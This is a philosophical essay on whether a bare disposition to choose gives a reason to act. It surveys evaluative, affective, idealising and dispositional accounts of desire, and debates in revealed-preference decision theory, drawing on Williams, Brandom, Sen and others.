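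To apply the evaluative account, the colleague needs to know what the office worker thinks is good about taking a biscuit. He can ask her, though she might make up an answer, as Lhermitte's patients may have done. If she says that the biscuits keep her going until six, he still has to check that they do, because for Raz and Scanlon the reason comes from the benefit, not from her opinion of it. The record of seven afternoons out of ten shows neither her opinion nor the benefit. He could learn a little more by telling her that the biscuits have no effect on her energy. If she then stopped taking them, her belief about their effect was probably part of why she took them.

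### Feeling drawn to the act

Chang thinks the missing element is a feeling. She defines an affective desire as a state of being attracted to something, which requires no belief, or tendency to believe, that there is a reason for it. She distinguishes affective desires from urges, such as hunger and thirst, which are feelings that are not about anything, and she agrees that an urge to turn on radios gives no reason to do so. Smithies and Weiss, by contrast, describe hunger as an attraction towards eating, so philosophers who agree that attraction matters can disagree about which states involve it.

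Chang's main argument concerns ties. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands between two identical bales of hay. Chang supposes that the donkey simply feels like having the left bale, though nothing about that bale makes it better. If the donkey goes left, we can justify its choice by pointing to the attraction. If it goes right, its choice is puzzling, and we look for a reason that favours the right bale. Chang concludes that the donkey has most reason to go left, and that its attraction provides the deciding reason.

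Chang supports this with concessions from philosophers who generally deny that desires give reasons. Raz says that someone who is free to take either a pear or a banana acts irrationally if they want the banana but take the pear. Scanlon allows that feeling like taking one route home might be a reason to take it, though he considers such cases trivial. Derek Parfit's example is the touch of velvet, which some people like and others, including Parfit, dislike. Neither group is mistaken, and a person who likes the feel seems to have a reason to keep touching it. Chang argues that if attraction can give a reason when everything else is equal, it can give one in other cases too, even if stronger reasons often outweigh it.

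The donkey resembles the radio man standing between two idle switches, except that the man has only a disposition to press the left switch, whereas the donkey is attracted to the left bale. Someone who thinks it does not matter which switch the man presses may still think the donkey should have the bale it feels like having. Together, these judgements are some evidence that the attraction contributes something the disposition does not.

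Shaw (2020), in *Do Affective Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, explains the puzzling choice differently. Suppose somebody believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off, but does not conclude that the match is off. We are puzzled, and suspect that she is tired or not paying attention. Yet the reason to think that the match is off is the rain, not her belief that it is raining. Shaw proposes that choosing an option against one's attraction is puzzling in a similar way, because it suggests that something has disrupted the person's normal mental functioning. The chooser is not obviously foolish, since she had good enough reasons to take either fruit. We can therefore accept everything Chang says about how odd the choice is without accepting that the attraction was a normative reason.

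Shaw also separates three things philosophers might mean by saying that a mental state provides a reason. The state may make the person aware of a reason, as seeing an apple on the table makes her aware of a fact that supports believing it is there. It may itself be the reason, as an unpleasant pain in the leg is a reason to take a painkiller. Or it may only help explain why an action is rational. Shaw thinks the "subjective reasons" of Smithies and Weiss are of this last kind and are not necessarily normative reasons. If so, their affective account may show why it makes sense for someone to act on an attraction without showing that anything counts in favour of the act.

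This objection is weaker against the velvet example than against the donkey example. A person who likes the feel of velvet gets a pleasant experience from it, and it is hard to see what makes the experience pleasant other than her liking it. Value-based theorists can reply that the pleasure gives her the reason. Copp and Sobel have argued that such a reason still comes from a desire, because enjoying something involves liking it. Although this argument would help her side, Chang rejects it because a reason can depend on something without coming from it. For example, people must exist to have reasons, but nobody thinks that their existence is the source of those reasons.

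Smithies and Weiss defend attraction against the charge that it is only a compulsion unless the person believes the act is valuable. They say that a compulsion presents an act as inevitable, whereas an attraction presents it in a positive light. Someone may, for example, feel an irresistible urge to vomit without finding the prospect appealing. They also describe what they call recalcitrant desire, in which a person feels attracted to something she knows has no value. Since she does not believe the thing is good, her attraction cannot consist in that belief.

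They hold, however, that if a man feels drawn to turning on a radio only because he dislikes silence, the attraction adds nothing to the reason his dislike already gives him. They also hold that a person can have such a reason without feeling anything when acting. Someone engrossed in conversation at a salad bar may pass over the tomatoes because of a standing aversion that she would feel if she thought about eating one. They therefore accept that some reasons rest on dispositions, specifically dispositions to feel.

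The philosopher Michael Smith suggests that the radio man instead lacks a tendency to like the result, and so would take no pleasure in a radio being on. Smithies and Weiss object that a person can tell by reflection whether a prospect attracts her, but not whether she will enjoy it. People look forward to retirement and then find it boring, or dread a party and then have a good time. To test their proposal, an observer would have to find out how the office worker feels about a biscuit before she takes it; to test Smith's, how she feels afterwards.

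The record of her choices shows neither feeling directly. Smithies and Weiss imagine an "affective zombie", which has no feelings but has other states that motivate behaviour just as feelings do in us. Galen Strawson imagines the reverse, creatures called Weather Watchers that have thoughts, feelings and desires but no disposition to behave in any way. Milligan warns in *Whimsical Desires* that if we count remote conditions, such as what the Weather Watchers would do if they could act, it will always make sense to say that a creature with a desire has a disposition to act. In ordinary people, though, attraction and action normally go together, so the colleague can treat the office worker's habit as some evidence that biscuits attract her.

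### What would survive informed deliberation

Other philosophers start with the motives a person has and ask which she would keep if she knew more and reasoned better. Bernard Williams (1981) gives the best-known version in *Internal and External Reasons*. He starts with a simple model, on which a person has a reason to do whatever would serve one of her desires, and then corrects it.

The first correction concerns false beliefs. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams thinks it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the contents with tonic and drink them, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has. A desire therefore gives a person no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if he wrongly believes that the act would help to satisfy it. Williams adds that if the man drinks, he acts rationally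 relative to his false belief. Smithies and Weiss say that the same man has good reasons to drink, but they mean subjective reasons, so the two descriptions are compatible.

The second correction is that more than ordinary desires count as motives. Williams's term for all of a person's motives is her "subjective motivational set", which also includes ways of evaluating things, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and projects. He counts as deliberation not only finding the means to an end, but also fitting several aims into one day, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make for an entertaining evening. By imagining an outcome more vividly, a person may also lose her desire for it or acquire a new one. Her reasons depend on what she could reach from her present motives by such thinking, and she may not know what those reasons are.

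Williams argues that there are probably no reasons of any other kind. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James, whose family insist that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. The argument has four steps:

1. If something is a reason for an action, it must be possible for someone to act for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain the action.
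2. The family tradition could not explain Owen's enlisting unless he became motivated by it, presumably by coming to believe that it was a reason to enlist.
3. If the family are right, Owen could reach this belief and the new motivation by deliberating correctly.
4. Deliberation has to start from motives that Owen already has. If it could lead him from those motives to enlisting, he already had a reason of the kind Williams accepts. If it could not, the family's claim is false.

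The conclusion is hardest to accept when someone does not care about something he needs. Suppose a man needs medicine but has no interest in his health, and neither correcting his false beliefs nor further deliberation would change that. Williams accepts that this man has no reason, in his sense, to take the medicine. He replies that we can seldom know all of this about anyone, and that when we say such a man has a reason, we often suspect that at some level he wants to be well. This is a fair point about most real patients, but it does not change the verdict on a man who fits the description exactly. Critics who find that verdict unacceptable can reject the fourth step and say that the man could recognise that health matters without deriving this from anything he already wanted.

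Williams's account does not clearly settle the case of the radio man. His disposition need not depend on a false belief, and turning on a radio satisfies it. So if the disposition belongs to his motivational set, the gin and petrol test does not exclude it. Williams also excludes some unconscious motives, whose connection with the resulting action may be only symbolic, but the radio man can reason sensibly about where to find radios that are off. To deny him a reason, someone who accepts Williams's account would probably have to say that a bare disposition is not enough to belong in the set with loyalties and projects.

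David Lewis's account excludes the radio man more clearly. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This definition leaves open what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Lewis answers that to value a thing is to desire to desire it, and that conditions are ideal when we imagine as fully as possible what having it would be like. His example is a thoughtful addict who desires his drug but hates having that desire, and so does not value the drug. The radio man has no desire to want radios on. Unless imagining it more fully would give him that desire, having radios on is not a value for him.

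Smith (1989) contributed a dispositional theory of rightness to the same symposium, and thought that such a theory would derive partly from a dispositional theory of value like Lewis's. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) and later papers, he applied the approach to reasons. Roughly, a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of herself would want her to do in her actual situation. This version has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones and a coherent set of desires. She is an adviser rather than an example to copy. Smith borrows Gary Watson's case of a squash player who, after losing badly, feels like hitting his opponent with his racket. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, he would lose his temper, so his adviser would want him to leave.

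These accounts must all explain why a disposition under ideal conditions should make something worth pursuing. If information and imagination help only because they let people see what is good, then Quinn seems to be right that the reason comes from the goodness. If they do not help in that way, it is unclear why a person's responses after careful thought should count for more than her responses under hypnosis. The best reply is that people already correct their own desires by getting the facts right and removing conflicts, without first agreeing on a theory of value. This makes the choice of conditions less arbitrary, but people who meet them may still want different things. Smith hopes that fully rational people would agree in their desires, so a man who remained coherently indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays would be a problem for him. Williams can accept that people with different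 motives have different reasons.

To apply any of these accounts, an observer would have to find out what a person would want in conditions that may never occur. Someone who sees the man pour petrol into his tonic might conclude that he likes petrol, but would learn more by telling him what is in the bottle and watching again. For most choices, the relevant information is harder to supply, and the observer would also need to know which conflicts among her aims the person would resolve if she thought about them. Behaviour is better evidence when conditions are good, but the observer usually has to learn from another source how good they were.

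### A wider set of dispositions

The remaining approach adds further dispositions that exist now and do not depend on ideal conditions. In *Slaves of the Passions*, Mark Schroeder describes a desire as a disposition that involves attention as well as action. Suppose Ronnie loves dancing, Bradley does not, and there will be dancing at a party tonight. The news strikes Ronnie as important, he keeps thinking about it, and it prompts him to go. Bradley is unmoved by the same news. Schroeder holds that Ronnie's desire explains why the dancing is a reason for him, but not for Bradley, to go. His account resembles Scanlon's in the role it gives to attention, but Schroeder wants to explain reasons by desires, so he cannot define a desire as a state in which things seem to be reasons.

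Smithies and Weiss object that the radio man might satisfy this condition. The thought that there are radios upstairs might seize his attention and send him up to turn them on, although he still felt nothing in favour of doing so. Schroeder could reply that such a man has a reason, but an extremely weak one, relying on his warning against trusting judgements that somebody has no reason at all. Someone who thinks that the radio man clearly has no reason will conclude that a disposition combined with attention is still not enough to give him one.

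Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) offers a general theory of attitudes, from beliefs and hopes to hating jazz, and his *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) applies it to desire. He calls his view liberal dispositionalism because it includes dispositions to feel and think as well as to behave. For example, if he wants his daughter to do well at school, he tends to encourage her and to leave her alone while she does her homework. He also tends to feel pleased when she succeeds and anxious when she stops trying, and to make plans that support her education. On this view, having the desire is just fitting this pattern closely enough, much as being an extravert is fitting the extravert's pattern closely enough.

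Because people can fit such a pattern to different degrees, it is sometimes neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that someone has a desire. Schwitzgebel's example is a dieter who reaches for chocolate cake, tells himself that he shouldn't eat it, and looks away. The radio man fits part of the pattern, since he pursues radios and can plan how to reach them, but he is never pleased when one comes on or disappointed when it won't. On this theory he has at most an incomplete desire. A feeling without the other dispositions is also incomplete, a "wraith" of a desire in Schwitzgebel's words. He therefore disagrees with Smithies and Weiss, who say that the madman's desires match his feelings, even when he is motivated to do the opposite.

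Schwitzgebel treats valuing in the same way. He describes a young neighbour, Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck and said he could not afford a four-year college. If Ethan's actions and reactions generally fit this choice, we can say that he wants the truck more than college, values it more, or thinks it more important, and these descriptions differ only slightly. In *Desiring, Valuing and Believing Good* (2012), Schwitzgebel remarks that wanting something and believing it would be good separate only in unusual psychological circumstances. This helps explain why the evaluative and affective accounts must rely on such odd cases. In most people, attraction, evaluation and action occur together, so it is difficult to tell which of them matters.

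Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object to Schwitzgebel's theory. They argue that attitudes are stored mental representations, and that these explain psychological phenomena that a list of dispositions does not. Schwitzgebel answers that the mind's inner structure matters only because it supports the dispositions, so aliens built quite differently would have desires if their dispositions fitted the pattern.

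That dispute is not about whether desires give reasons. Schwitzgebel allows that a person can value a genocidal cause, so a further argument is needed to show that people have reason to pursue what they value. Anyone making that argument must explain why a group of dispositions gives a reason when a disposition to choose does not. If only the feelings in the group give the reason, the affective account is correct and the other dispositions are unnecessary. A defender could reply that caring about something consists in the whole group of dispositions, and that caring gives the reason. Many people will find this plausible for a father who cares how his daughter gets on, but it assumes that caring gives reasons, which Raz and Scanlon would deny.

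Behaviour can show more of what this approach requires than of what the other accounts require. The colleague could notice whether the office worker complains when the tin is empty, goes out in the rain to buy more biscuits or turns down a meeting at three o'clock. Each would make it more likely that she wants the biscuits and does not just take them. Her private feelings would still be partly hidden from him. If she is like the dieter, further observation will not settle whether she really wants a biscuit, because on Schwitzgebel's view the question has no simple answer.

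### Which dispositions count

Someone can reject the constitutive claim and still think that reasons depend on dispositions. Williams, Smith and Schroeder do, and Lewis holds a similar view about value, but none of them relies only on dispositions to choose. Smithies and Weiss rely on dispositions to feel, David Gauthier on considered preferences, and Robert Brandom on practical commitments. All these philosophers disagree mainly about which dispositions count. Raz and Scanlon deny, with small exceptions, that any disposition is a source of reasons. Chang takes a middle position, that some reasons come from a person's desires and others from the value of what she desires.

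| Account | What it adds to the disposition | Verdict on the radio man | What behaviour alone could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | The person sees something good in the act | No reason | Little about what she thinks is good, and less about whether she is right |
| Affective | She feels attracted to the act, or is disposed to | No reason | Some evidence of attraction, if feeling and action go together in her as they usually do |
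| Idealising | The motive would survive true information and good deliberation | Unclear on Williams's version; on Lewis's, probably nothing of value to him | What she chooses given her present beliefs; more if she is well informed |
| Wider dispositions | She also tends to notice, feel and think in ways that fit the choice | At most a very weak reason or an incomplete desire | Much of the pattern, if the record is long and varied, but not her private feelings |

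## Arguments in decision theory about preferences read off from choices

Many twentieth-century economists tried to do as much as they could with choices alone, while philosophers looked for something to add to a bare disposition to choose. The economists showed that an observer can derive a good deal from consistent choices, including a numerical scale that looks like a measure of value. Decision theorists still disagree about what this scale explains and whether it can justify anything.

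### The weak axiom

Economists once understood utility as pleasure, and later as an index of preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to analyse consumers' behaviour without mentioning utility. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, recounts that Samuelson started from choice and needed only one simple restriction on it, which economists now call the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If someone who obeys the axiom picks x when she could have had y, she will not pick y on another occasion when she could have had x.

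Let C(S) stand for the option a person chooses from a set S. The axiom is then:

If C(S) = x, and y is another option in S, then C(T) ≠ y for every set T that contains x.

For a shopper, the options are the bundles of goods she can afford. Suppose she buys bundle x at prices p and a different bundle y at prices q, and let p·x stand for the cost of x at prices p. The axiom becomes:

If p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y.

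The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if a shopper could have afforded bundle y when she bought a different bundle x, x must have cost more than y when she bought y. Suppose that on Monday buns cost £1 and coffees £2, and an office manager buys four buns and three coffees for £10. Six buns and two coffees would also have cost £10. On Tuesday buns cost £2 and coffees £1, and he buys six buns and two coffees for £14, although Monday's order would have cost only £11. He has violated the axiom, because on each day he could have afforded the other day's order but didn't choose it.

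Utility can be reintroduced as a summary of consistent choices. Suppose a woman chooses coffee whenever it is available, and tea when the only options are tea and water. An economist can summarise her choices from all four possible sets of two or more drinks by giving coffee the number 3, tea 2 and water 1, and saying that she takes the available drink with the highest number. The numbers 50, 2 and −7 would work just as well, since only their order matters. Later economists, beginning with Hendrik Houthakker in 1950, worked out which patterns of choice can be summarised this way when there are many goods and prices.

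### What the numbers can justify

Suppose a woman asks a friend why she should have coffee rather than tea, and he answers that coffee has the highest utility for her. If utility only summarises her choices, he has told her only that she chooses coffee when she can get it. She already knew that, and was asking for a reason to choose it. She also can't go wrong by his standard. If she chooses tea tomorrow, she hasn't failed to maximise her utility. An economist would revise the numbers or conclude that no numbers fit her choices, but neither result would imply that she should have chosen coffee.

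The friend could still give her some advice based only on her choices, by telling her to be consistent. Dietrich and List report that the philosopher Samir Okasha defends a behavioural reading of decision theory when the aim is to prescribe how people should choose, but prefers a mental reading when the aim is to explain what they do. On a behavioural reading, the prescriptions apply to the whole pattern of choices. For example, someone who takes coffee over tea and tea over water should not take water over coffee. This does not tell her which drink to have, because she could remove the inconsistency by changing any one of the three choices.

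A person might ask why her preferences should be consistent. The usual answer is that somebody could exploit her if they were not. If she will pay a penny to exchange water for tea, another to exchange tea for coffee and a third to exchange coffee for water, she can end up with the water she started with and three pennies less. This gives her a reason to avoid the cycle only if she has a reason to keep her money, and her choices do not supply that reason.

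Her choices can still be evidence of her reasons. That she always takes coffee suggests that she enjoys it, and the enjoyment may well justify having another cup. But utility as Samuelson's successors define it does not support the constitutive claim, because a number that represents a disposition to choose cannot justify the choice any better than the disposition can.

### Gauthier's amendments

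In *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?*, Brandom (2011) approaches the same difficulty through David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), an attempt to derive morality from rational choice. Gauthier amends the economists' theory, and Brandom argues that the amendments take Gauthier further from that theory than he thinks.

Brandom traces two traditions to the Enlightenment's response to the physics of Galileo and Newton, which describes a world without values. Enlightenment philosophers responded by treating values as something people introduce by what they do. In the tradition that leads to economics, people value a thing by pursuing it at the expense of other things, and an observer can describe this without words like "ought". In this tradition, utility measures a person's preferences, and she is rational if such a measure fits her dispositions to choose.

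Brandom calls the rival tradition minimal Kantianism. Its followers think that dispositions to choose, and the preferences they reveal, can cause a choice but do not by themselves provide a reason for it. On their view, a person has a reason when she acknowledges that she ought to pursue some end. Value is then a standard that her preferences can fail to meet even if she chooses with perfect consistency. The view is minimal because it leaves out Kant's categorical imperative and his dismissal of inclination. It also allows that a person may simply find herself with certain commitments, as the economist's consumer finds herself with certain tastes.

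Gauthier places himself in the economists' tradition. He thinks that being rational means maximising a measure of preference, and that the theory of rationality does not cover which ends people should have. But he changes the economists' idea of preference by counting what people say they prefer as well as what they choose. He also holds that only considered preferences, which are stable under experience and reflection, give people reasons. He calls the measure of preferences revealed in choice "utility" and the measure of considered preferences "value". On his view, someone can therefore choose against her own reasons, which was impossible in the example of the woman with the coffee.

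Brandom thinks Gauthier was right to make these changes, and one of his arguments concerns cyclic choices. We want to say that somebody disposed to choose A over B, B over C and C over A is irrational. But no utility function fits her choices, so if a preference is by definition something that a utility function measures, she has no preferences among the three options. Having no preferences is not irrational.

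This argument works only against economists who define preference by utility. Others say that a person who picks A over B reveals a preference for A, and they can describe cyclic preferences without difficulty. Guala gives an example with three cars. Car X is more comfortable and faster than car Y, Y is more comfortable and cheaper than Z, and Z is faster and cheaper than X. A buyer who compares two cars at a time and always takes the one that is better on more of the three criteria will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Economists who can describe these preferences still have to explain what is wrong with them.

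Weakness of will provides another argument against equating preferences with choices. A woman smokes, insists that she would rather be healthy, and believes that smoking will make her ill. If her preferences are her choices, she prefers to smoke, and her protests are mistaken or insincere. Brandom thinks it is better to accept that she has conflicting preferences, one of which shows only in what she says. A behaviourist could reply that the conflict may show in her choices too, if she pays for a course to help her stop on Monday and buys cigarettes on Tuesday. But her own account might show whether the lapse was the cigarettes or the course, which a list of her purchases would not.

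### Preferences as commitments

If people can have preferences that show only in speech, understanding what a preference is requires knowing what such speech expresses. Brandom imagines a foreign language with one comparative verb. Its speakers generally use the verb to report what they are disposed to choose, but sometimes use it without any such disposition. Something must determine whether the verb means "prefer" or something looser, such as "prefer or admire more". Brandom finds no answer in Gauthier, so he proposes that people who state a preference commit themselves to choosing in a certain way.

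Someone who says that he prefers Bach to Brahms commits himself, other things being equal, to listening to Bach when he has to choose between them. More exactly, to prefer outcome A to outcome B is to be committed to a pattern of reasoning:

If doing X is necessary and sufficient for A, doing Y is necessary and sufficient for B, and I cannot do both, then I should do X unless I have competing commitments.

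The commitment counts as a preference rather than a general rule because it binds only the speaker. A person can make it, like a promise, without being disposed to keep it. The smoker has made such a commitment but is disposed to act against it.

Brandom also uses promises to explain what is wrong with cyclic preferences. A man can promise to drive a friend to the airport at ten and promise to take his son to rowing practice at the same time, but he cannot be entitled to both promises. Likewise, someone who states cyclic preferences takes on commitments that she cannot be entitled to all at once. When she considers her preferences, she works out where each would lead and gives up those she cannot endorse alongside the rest. She must also be prepared to stand by the ones she keeps. If she says she prefers to elect the city council by districts but would probably change her mind if she looked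 into it, she has not endorsed anything.

Brandom also considers whether Gauthier could define a preference as whatever must be added to beliefs to get a possible reason for action. Many philosophers hold, for example, that rain and the fact that an umbrella would keep her dry do not give a woman a complete reason to open her umbrella unless she also prefers to stay dry. But the definition explains preferences by means of reasons, and Gauthier wants to do the reverse. It is also too broad. A bank clerk who acknowledges an obligation to wear a tie at work may have a reason to put one on even if he doesn't care about the rule, and the definition would then count his acknowledgement as a preference. Gauthier's allies will say that the clerk must at least want to keep his job. Brandom replies that they cannot build this into the definition of a reason, because it is the point in dispute.

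He concludes that Gauthier has accepted the minimal Kantians' position without realising it. Anyone who thinks the smoker has a reason to stop, and is irrational to ignore it, already accepts that people can have reasons they are not disposed to act on.

On this account, a disposition that a person cannot put into words is "rationally inert", because she cannot reason from it. This counts against the constitutive claim. Brandom does say that people implicitly commit themselves to certain choices by being disposed to make them, so a defender of the claim could argue that the office worker's habit commits her to biscuits. But he counts a commitment as a reason only if the person is entitled to it, and having a habit does not entitle her to it.

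### What a defender of Gauthier can answer

Brandom admits that Gauthier has good grounds for resisting this interpretation. If people form considered preferences by deciding which commitments to endorse, it is hard to see why they should consider only preferences and not promises or the duties of their jobs. Gauthier wants to leave those out, so a defender can say that Brandom has replaced his theory instead of uncovering what it implied. Brandom also says that he ignores the last stage of the theory, which Gauthier calls constrained maximisation. Roughly, Gauthier thinks people do better if they are disposed to keep agreements with others who will keep them too, even when breaking one would bring an immediate gain. What a person finally has reason to do depends on this constraint as well as her considered preferences, and Brandom's account has no separate place for it.

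A defender might also deny that statements of preference express commitments. Lewis's thoughtful addict could sincerely say, "I prefer the drug, and I wish I didn't." He seems to report a state of mind without committing himself to anything. The defender could then say that the foreign verb means "prefer" if speakers use it to report the state that, together with their beliefs, normally moves them to choose. The smoker is reporting such a state, though hers is too weak to stop her smoking. This accounts for most of what Brandom wanted to explain, without mentioning what people ought to do.

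But a defender who takes this line still has to explain why considered preferences give reasons when others do not. Stability under experience and reflection separates lasting preferences from passing ones, but a lasting preference can be as pointless as a brief one. Brandom has a similar problem because he allows people to change their preferences, unlike their promises, whenever they like. It is not obvious how a commitment that someone may drop at any moment can give her a reason to stick to it.

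### The guest and the last apple

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used a polite guest to show that choices do not reveal, without help, even whether they are consistent. When the bowl reaches the guest with one apple in it, he declines. When it holds two apples, he takes one. If a and b are the apples and n is taking nothing, then:

C({a, n}) = n, but C({a, b, n}) = a.

The guest is not confused, but he has violated the weak axiom, since he chose nothing over the apple and then chose the apple when he could have had nothing. Someone who always takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy is not confused either, but Dietrich and List point out that this person also violates the axiom.

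Another guest might have the same record because he is easily muddled and forgets, whenever he sees several pieces of fruit, that he doesn't want any. He may well be inconsistent, but an observer can tell him apart from the first guest only by finding out what each was trying to do. Sen concluded that it makes no sense to call a set of choices consistent or inconsistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. In another of his examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because she would learn something about her host from the offer.

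Economists usually respond by describing the options more carefully. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, so the polite guest never faces the same option twice and cannot violate the axiom. This is reasonable in his case, but the method needs a limit. If any difference between two occasions makes the options different, nobody can violate the axiom. Even the office manager would not have violated it, since he bought buns-on-Monday and then buns-on-Tuesday.

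The philosopher John Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice can deny that his preferences are circular by saying that staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. For Broome, this defence succeeds only if it is rational for Maurice to care about the difference. An observer would therefore have to judge what is worth caring about before judging whether Maurice's preferences were consistent.

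### Behavioural and mental interpretations

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer would keep such judgements out of economics. Dietrich and List find three claims in Gul and Pesendorfer's 2008 defence of "mindless economics". The first is that economists should test their theories only against people's choices. The second is that a theory has no content beyond its implications for choice, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory. The third is that economic theories should represent choice behaviour, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

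Dietrich and List reply that no science has a fixed stock of evidence. Physicists have learned to observe things that earlier physicists could only postulate, and economists might similarly learn to use what people say or how their brains respond. Even if choices were the only evidence, economic theories could still be about more than choices, just as archaeologists use pots and pans as evidence for theories about how people once lived. Dietrich and List identify preferences largely by their role in motivating action. They do not think that mentalism commits economists to studying the brain, since the mind and the brain belong to different levels of explanation.

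This is a dispute about how to explain behaviour, and Dietrich and List explicitly set normative economics aside. If they are right, an economist can explain a purchase by a real preference that existed before it. It would not follow that the buyer had any reason to satisfy that preference, since the paint drinker's desire was also real. Gul and Pesendorfer's claims also concern explanation and prediction, but they accept a thin form of evaluation, in which economists judge institutions by people's revealed preferences. This requires a further premise connecting what people choose with what is worth bringing about, perhaps that people choose what is good for them.

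Guala rejects both interpretations. He uses a well-known argument about belief against the behaviourists. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, whereas Tony prefers Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences, so an observer cannot infer what either man prefers without knowing what he believes. The observer could try to infer their beliefs from their behaviour, but would need to know their preferences to do so.

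Guala concludes that preferences are dispositions that depend on belief, and that different mechanisms can produce the same preference. For example, Tony falls ill after eating pepperoni pizza. He refuses the next one he is offered because of a gut feeling, the second because he remembers the illness, and the third out of habit, without thinking. According to Guala, Tony has the same preference on all three occasions. Some preferences do not belong to a mind. If three members of a hiring committee rank three candidates differently and vote on them in pairs, the committee may prefer Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown and Brown to Smith, because of the voting rule. Laboratory mice that have to work for different kinds of water also have preferences in this sense.

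This is an attractive account of how economists use the word, and it makes the constitutive claim harder to believe. When Tony refused the pizza with his illness in mind, he acted on a consideration that he took to count against eating it. Later, when he refused out of habit, he need not have been acting on any consideration. If his preference was the same on both occasions, then someone who knows only the preference cannot tell whether Tony acted for a reason, let alone a good one. Similarly, a majority of the committee favours Smith over Jones, but it would be strange to say that the committee's disposition to pick Smith itself counts in her favour.

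In her defence of the behavioural interpretation, Thoma concedes part of the argument about belief. The observer has to describe the options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs. If Tony thinks that Vesuvio is closed, for example, the observer should not describe him as choosing between two open restaurants. The observer should also mention any feature that the chooser believes an option has, if she would choose differently without it. Thoma argues that once the options are described this way, the observer can still treat preferences as patterns of choice, without saying what motivates them.

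Thoma (2021) gives another argument against the mental interpretation in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. In everyday explanations we mention broad desires, such as wanting coffee. The preferences in decision theory have to be much more specific, such as preferring to drink coffee in the morning, when one is not running late and there is enough left for a flatmate. Thoma doubts that people form such detailed attitudes before they pour a cup. If the theory is only about choices, economists can apply it to people who deliberate, people who act on impulse, and even rats and pigeons, without guessing at what goes on in their minds.

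Critics answer that Thoma reintroduces motivation under another name. A feature makes a difference to what someone chooses because she cares about it, so an observer looking for such features is looking for what her preferences respond to. Critics also deny that mental states have to be conscious or spelled out in detail. A woman who drinks coffee on ordinary mornings, but tea before important meetings to stay calm, may never think about meetings while drinking coffee. Her preference could still be a state that would respond to a meeting if there were one. Someone who identifies mental states by what they do can, like a behaviourist, leave their inner workings unexamined.

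The critics use a second example from Guala. Neither Tony nor Vincent gives money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to go ahead but believes that nobody else will pay, whereas Vincent hates Christmas fairs. If Tony regrets that there will be no fair, this suggests that he would contribute if others did. A theorist who treats preferences as mental states can easily explain why his regret is relevant evidence. A behaviourist who counts hypothetical choices can also predict that Tony would contribute, but will find it harder to explain why the regret is relevant.

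The critics have the stronger case about how to interpret economic theory, although Thoma is right that the behavioural reading covers more kinds of chooser. Neither side has shown anything about normative reasons. Thoma suggests that decision theorists can use patterns of choice to work out the broader desires that move people, which would be a way to discover their motivating reasons. This would support the evidential claim only if those desires tended to be for things people had reason to want.

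### Whether preferences constrain choice

These interpretations affect what a rational person may choose. If preferences are only patterns of choice, nobody can choose against a preference on a single occasion, and a theorist can require only that a person's choices fit together. With Thoma's way of describing options, even this requirement is weak. Suppose a guest takes apples only from blue bowls. The colour affects what he does, so it belongs in the description of his options, and his choices then fit together. That should satisfy an economist who wants to predict what he will eat. Under Broome's proposal, someone would first have to explain why it is rational to care about the bowl's colour.

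If preferences are judgements, they can constrain choice more directly. Thoma cites the philosopher Richard Bradley among those who understand preferences as judgements about which option is more desirable, all things considered. On this view, a woman who judges that tea would be better but pours herself coffee has made a mistake by her own standards. But if she judged that drinking paint would be best and drank it, her choice would fit her preference, and she could still have no good reason for it. Broome has argued that such consistency requirements apply to combinations of attitudes, so she could satisfy them just as well by giving up the preference. He also recognises how hard it is to show that people have any reason to satisfy them.

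Ralph Wedgwood asks where preferences get the authority to settle what it is rational to choose. Many decision theorists hold that a rational person maximises expected utility, where utility measures her preferences. This requires her preferences to satisfy axioms such as transitivity. Wedgwood considers several meanings of "preference" and argues that we can explain why rationality requires people to satisfy these axioms only if a preference is a judgement that one option is better than another. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C, so somebody who judges otherwise has made an error. It is much less clear why mere dispositions to choose must be transitive. If preferences are judgements of value, their authority comes from the value they are about, and Wedgwood concludes that rational people maximise the expected choiceworthiness of their options. Someone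 who accepts his argument cannot use utility to explain what makes an option worth choosing.

### A model that starts from reasons

Dietrich and List (2009) reverse the usual order and derive preferences from reasons. In their model, an option has various properties, and some of these properties are the person's motivating reasons. She also has a *weighing relation*, which ranks different combinations of them. Let M(x) stand for the motivating properties that x has. Then:

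She weakly prefers x to y if and only if M(x) ranks at least as high as M(y).

If different properties begin to motivate her, her preferences can change while the weighing relation stays the same.

The model can explain the polite guest's choices with a single ranking once it includes properties that depend on what else is available, as it does in later work by Dietrich and List. Suppose that two properties motivate him: an apple tastes good (T), and taking the last one leaves nothing for anybody else (L). He prefers an option with only T to one with neither property, and an option with neither to one with both. When there is one apple, taking it has both properties and declining has neither, so he declines. When there are two, taking one has only T, so he accepts.

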